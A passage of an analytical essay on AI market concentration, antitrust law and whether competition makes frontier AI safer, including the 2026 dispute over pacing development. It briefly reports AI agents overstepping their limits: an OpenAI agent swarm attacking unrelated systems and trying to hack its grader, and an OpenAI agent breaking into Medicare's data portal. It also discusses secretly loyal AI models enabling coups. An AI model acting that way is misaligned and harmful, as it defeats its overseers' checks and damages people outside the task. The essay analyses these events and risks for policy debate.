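| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

An 86 percent share would by itself give AI chips a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,400. So concentration is severe in hardware and much milder closer to the user, as Goldstein and Salib roughly conceded in a footnote. Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the wrong end of the supply chain, and that antitrust cannot reach the hardware because it is in foreign or state hands. The second claim goes too far, since Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, is American, and ASML is subject to European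 competition law. The real difficulty for antitrust is that ASML and TSMC became indispensable largely by doing things nobody else could do, which is legal. Nvidia's position looks less secure than ASML's, since Google already trains its models on its own chips.

The cloud figure probably understates the problem for frontier labs, because it covers ordinary web hosting and business software as well as the clusters that train models. Few companies can afford to build those clusters. Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* reports that for 2026 Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Some of this is unrelated to AI, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses. These sums are evidence that the four companies are competing, but they also make it very hard for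 a fifth to join them. A new lab can rent clusters instead, but only if the owners, who also sell models, offer it decent terms.

For models, the answer depends heavily on which customers we count. Akimitsu's figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models, and its customers are unusually willing to switch between them. Ordinary users mostly stay with the chatbot they know. Barnett cites an estimate that ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2025, which would put the index above 5,600.

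Even a lab with loyal users has to compete with open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models, rather than the six months Goldstein and Salib had assumed. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. American businesses use the Chinese models too. A congressional report described by The Record (November 2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, names Airbnb and DoorDash. If a closed lab doubled its prices, many more customers would have a reason to settle for slightly older technology.

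This pressure may not last, because it depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship in November, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. The congressional report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work. Open-weight models also need chips and data centres to run on. If models become cheap and interchangeable, much of the profit may go to whoever owns the computing power.

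The market has grown fast, which bears on the question Korinek and Vipra left open. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is enough to support several frontier labs for now, so Goldstein and Salib currently have the stronger argument about models. Their argument applies only partly to cloud and not to chips.

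### The Google search case

AI could also weaken an old monopoly, or let its owner extend it into a new market. American courts have already had to decide which is more likely. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts beside search results. Google handled nearly 90 percent of American searches in 2020, and about 95 percent on phones. It paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion in 2021 to make Google the default search engine. These contracts kept rivals from gaining the users, and therefore the data, they needed to improve.

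The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. At first it also wanted Google to give up its investments in AI companies and make no new ones. In March 2025 it dropped the investment demand and instead asked that Google notify it of future AI investments, including those too small for ordinary merger review.

In September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, browser, voice assistant and Gemini app, but allowed Google to keep paying for placement. Google must also share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results while they build their own. The measures last six years. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

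Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". It had barely come up in the 2023 trial, but it was a central topic by the hearings on remedies. Apple executives had linked a fall in Safari searches to the use of AI tools. Mehta thought AI companies had the money and technology to challenge Google as no ordinary search company had in many years, so he was cautious about a drastic remedy. He also saw that Google could use the same default payments to promote Gemini, which is why the ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini too. Judge Brinkema reasoned similarly about AI when she declined to break up Google's advertising business a year later.

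Barnett compares antitrust enforcers in AI to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they haven't yet committed. But Mehta's leniency also rested on a forecast of competition that had not yet displaced Google, and he admitted that judges are not especially good at forecasting. Google may lose its monopoly to OpenAI if people turn from search to chatbots, or it may keep its users by putting Gemini in front of them in Search, Chrome and Android. Shaxson's argument for early breakups would apply here, since a Chrome independent of Google could have offered its users any company's AI.

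### What the authorities are investigating

American inquiries have concentrated on deals between large technology companies and AI developers. In January 2024, the FTC demanded information about Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a year later it reported that the partnerships could harm competition. It also opened a broad investigation of Microsoft that includes its cloud and AI businesses. The Justice Department has looked into Nvidia's sales practices and Google's hiring of key staff from the chatbot company Character.AI. Barnett found that, by the end of 2025, the inquiries into the partnerships had either stopped at an early stage or might still be under way.

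The European Commission's more recent inquiries concern companies that could use their existing market position to control access to AI. In November 2025 it began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", a legal status that carries ongoing duties to customers and rivals. In December it opened cases on Meta's rules for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp and on Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' work for AI. Shaxson's argument applies better to these companies than to the frontier labs, because WhatsApp and YouTube are hard to replace and their owners sell AI products that compete with those of the businesses seeking access.

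### Many companies, few people in control

Even in a market with several healthy rivals, a handful of people can make the decisions inside those companies. Market shares don't measure this, because they only show how customers are divided among companies.

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026, for example, gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only once the number of co-founders in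 the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

Control by a few people is common in the AI industry. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet. Defenders can say that founders with secure control are freer to turn down profitable but harmful business, and that trustees who own no stock have less to gain from a high share price. But both safeguards depend on the character of a few people whom the public did not choose and cannot remove.

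Power can also be concentrated by country. Akimitsu calculates that the index for developers of frontier models is around 500 when each company is counted separately, but above 5,000 when they are grouped by nationality, because almost all of them are American or Chinese. More competition among American labs would not reduce this concentration by country.

Competition limits what a lab's controllers can do to its customers, who can leave if prices rise or the product gets worse. It protects everyone else much less. Someone whose job or safety depends on how a lab releases a powerful model may never have been its customer, and so cannot put pressure on it by leaving.

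Shaxson's claim that private power is dangerous whatever its effect on prices therefore applies well to the frontier labs, but his main remedy does not. Seven founders can legally hold one very powerful share. If an authority split a lab whose customers already had alternatives, it might create two companies with equally powerful owners. Limiting that power would take company law that restricts extra votes, or public-interest regulation that applies to every lab whoever controls it. Antitrust would be much more useful against Google, which a court has found to hold a monopoly in search and which also rents computing power to the labs it competes with.

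## Whether more competition makes AI safer

Competition can make AI cheaper but also more dangerous. Many people who work on technical safety think rivalry between frontier labs is a large part of the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks commercial competition can worsen the dangers he lists in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, including loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. If he is right, a lab's size matters less than how careful it is, because a careless lab with a small market share could still cause a catastrophe.

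The anti-monopoly movement starts with the question of who controls AI. In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, written for the Open Markets Institute, Von Thun (2023) argued that a few dominant firms would use AI to collect more data and manipulate people more effectively, then use their wealth to influence the rules. He counted "planetary extinction" among the improbable risks that companies use to distract policymakers.

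It is now hard to call loss of control a mere distraction, though it was easier in 2023. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small. Amodei, who competes with OpenAI, says that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

Shaxson supplies the general premises here, that private power is dangerous in itself and that dominant firms capture their regulators. The claims about AI risk come from allies such as von Thun.

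### The racing argument

If a lab delays a new model so its safety team can test it for three more months, a rival may release first and take its customers, investors and staff. The rival faces the same choice, and neither wants to wait alone, though both might prefer that everyone wait. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so see losing the race as dangerous as well as expensive.

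There is some evidence that this happens. Jan Leike, who resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in 2024, said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", a remark Felstead cites in an earlier article for Lawfare. Felstead also points out that no lab stopped when a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. That is weaker evidence, because the labs may have disagreed with the letter. Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense back then", since the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

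More developers also mean more chances of an accident. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of a serious accident, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Labs | Chance per lab | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2% | about 4% |
| Five | 2% | about 9.6% |
| One, unchecked | 10% | 10% |
| Five, cutting corners to keep up | 4% | about 18.5% |
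| Five, kept careful by rivalry | 1% | about 4.9% |

A single unchecked lab with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe is more dangerous than five labs with a 2 percent chance each. But if racing doubles the risk at each of the five, together they become far more dangerous than the single lab. The dispute is therefore mostly about how market structure affects how careful each lab is.

The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent. But labs copy each other's methods, so one flaw may appear in several models. Accidents would then cluster, and the chance of at least one would be below 9.6 percent. Some antitrust remedies, such as separating cloud companies from labs, would not directly change the number of labs, although fairer access to computing power might later let new ones in.

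### How rivalry affects a lab's care

Critics of monopoly reply that a dominant firm has little to fear, because its customers can't easily leave after an accident and it can use its profits to weaken the rules that might have prevented one. Von Thun therefore expects safety regulation to work better alongside action against monopolies. He also warns that if hospitals, banks and governments all depend on a few AI systems, a single failure could affect all of them.

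*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers some support for the idea that competition makes AI safer. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which labs compete to be responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This can only work if researchers have several employers to choose from. The evidence is his own account, though, and recruits can reward only the precautions they know about. He also concedes that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that its lead speeds up the whole field.

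Competition can also reward harmful behavior. The competition-law scholars Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi made this argument about markets in general in *Competition Overdose* (2020). The working paper *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* applies it to AI, arguing that where companies profit from surveillance and manipulation, more competition "can actually make things worse". If two chatbots compete for advertising revenue, for instance, the one better at keeping lonely people talking may win. Shaxson accepts part of this argument, so he wants privacy law and other rules alongside breakups.

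The same reasoning applies to accidents. A business that buys an AI agent benefits from a fast release, while a cyberattack by that agent may harm strangers. Competition should make labs more careful about harms their customers can see, such as lost files or wrong answers, but the catastrophic risks fall mostly on outsiders, who can't punish a lab by taking their business elsewhere. A monopolist has no more reason to care about outsiders, but it can at least delay a release without losing customers to a rival. The racing argument is therefore stronger for catastrophic risk, unless the law makes labs pay for the harm they cause or forbids the risky conduct directly.

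### The 2026 dispute over pacing

By mid-July 2026, the heads of three leading labs wanted some form of oversight for the most powerful models. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, and Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum led by the United States.

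On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building its successors. By pacing he did not mean that labs should stop training models, but that they should take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders check the result. He proposed three steps:

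- Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The second step raised the antitrust problem. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei thought some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call for a slowdown. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

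On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that paying subscribers could lose out. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and, according to Stan, treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. The weeks of joint work could be a bigger problem for the companies, depending on what they discussed.

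Officials were hostile too. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, gave his personal opinion that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360 reported that the Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging". It described the request as one for a broad exemption, rather than the narrow one Amodei had mentioned. The idea had found some sympathy in Congress, where senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

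Anti-monopoly writers objected for different reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse". Instead of an exemption, they proposed a structure for safety talks that could serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Shaxson's exception for "little people", if applied here, would also count against the request, since no frontier lab is little.

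Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom but does not trust the industry to police itself. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in place, whereas evaluators who depend on Anthropic's goodwill will either be outmatched or end up applying for jobs at the company.

At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

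Amodei's November essay went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. The legislation would answer much of Karpf's objection because the evaluators would have legal backing, although someone would still have to pay them enough to keep them independent.

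David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). He had made the same charge in August, when Fortune (2026) explained it as the claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models. The charge has some merit, since the largest labs already employ the lawyers and security teams that such rules require.

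Anthropic gives a reasonable answer in a post archived by The Code. It favours exempting small developers, as California's AI safety law does below a threshold of $500 million, and slowing only the best models while others catch up. The best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by three months, and the proposed wait is nearly as long, so the leaders could lose much of their advantage. But slowing the best models could also protect the leaders from each other, because none of them could suddenly pull ahead. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends on details such as the thresholds and who sets them.

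Sacks and Shaxson both warn of regulatory capture, but Sacks thinks strict rules would serve the incumbents, while Shaxson mostly fears that incumbents will weaken the rules and escape enforcement. A government that took both warnings seriously would write the rules itself and exempt small firms, and it would not need to let the largest labs agree on a pace in private.

### What competition law already allows

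Labs can do a good deal together without an exemption. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute at issue, covers agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead's analysis suggests roughly the following risks:

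| What the labs do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| One lab decides by itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs test models jointly, share safety findings or pool resources | Usually moderate or low, if they keep to safety |
| Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Higher, because one lab's failed test may stop another's work |
| Labs agree directly to pause together | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
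| Labs pause because a statute requires it | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Fear of an investigation may do the most damage in the cases in the middle of the table. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argues that the risk of an investigation may be enough to deter labs from useful work such as joint testing. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room to coordinate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

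A joint pause is much harder to defend. To make it work, labs would have to commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors, all of which would help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Safety may not be a valid defence either. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would be reckless to count on it.

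Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the authorities instead. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge their plan, and the FTC can give a similar opinion. One expert said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. The Chamber is a business lobby and the sample was small, but scepticism about an exemption is notable from such a source.

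Guidance would work well for joint testing but less well for a joint pause, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing. A statute that required labs to slow down under stated conditions would remove most of the risk of such lawsuits and leave the decision with elected officials.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

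Antitrust could hardly have prevented the break-in at the health portal. Breaking into a portal does not exclude a rival, so it is not an abuse of dominance. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2024) expected European authorities to struggle for a while to prove abuse of dominance by any AI company. Even if an authority had split OpenAI in two beforehand, both halves might have run the same flawed agent.

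Other rules fit the case better. Security requirements and limits on what agents can access might have stopped the intrusion, and a duty to monitor agents and report breaches promptly might have shortened the delay. Liability would give a lab a financial reason to protect people who are not its customers. A competition authority could still do some of this, because the FTC also enforces consumer protection law. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan as saying the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

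Antitrust might have helped indirectly, since on Shaxson's theory a less powerful industry would have been less able to resist such rules. But nobody has shown that lobbying by OpenAI caused the gap in this case. Competition law could also have discouraged labs from warning each other about similar behaviour in their agents, if they feared a lawsuit. The law already leaves room for such warnings, though, so clearer guidance would be enough to address that problem.

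### Concentrated power as a catastrophic risk

The two camps come closest to agreeing when they consider what people might do with AI that works as its owners intend. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that it matters "who controls those who control the AI". He explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and destroys democratic institutions.

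In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies a separate, more lenient legal regime. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security state. Eventually they can punish a firm or even a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. This is close to Shaxson's chokepoint, but on a larger scale than he had in mind when he wrote about supermarkets. An antitrust exemption for the largest labs would also be a special legal regime, even if its purpose was to slow AI down.

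Carvalho calls competition policy "a critical tool", but it addresses only part of his scenario. In another part, elites no longer need human workers or soldiers, and so lose their reasons to pay for public education or share power. In a third, people stop learning skills because machines do everything better. He notes that neither depends on how well the leading AI companies are protected from competition.

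Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more direct danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle, especially if someone had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person. The danger is greater if only a small group has access to the most capable models, so competition helps by keeping any one lab from getting far ahead. But competition does not reveal hidden loyalties, and detecting them takes audits and strong internal security.

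This risk also limits the racing argument. The surest way to end a race between labs would be to merge them into a single project, perhaps under a government, but that project would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues fear. Binding safety rules for several independent labs would slow the race without giving any one of them exclusive access.
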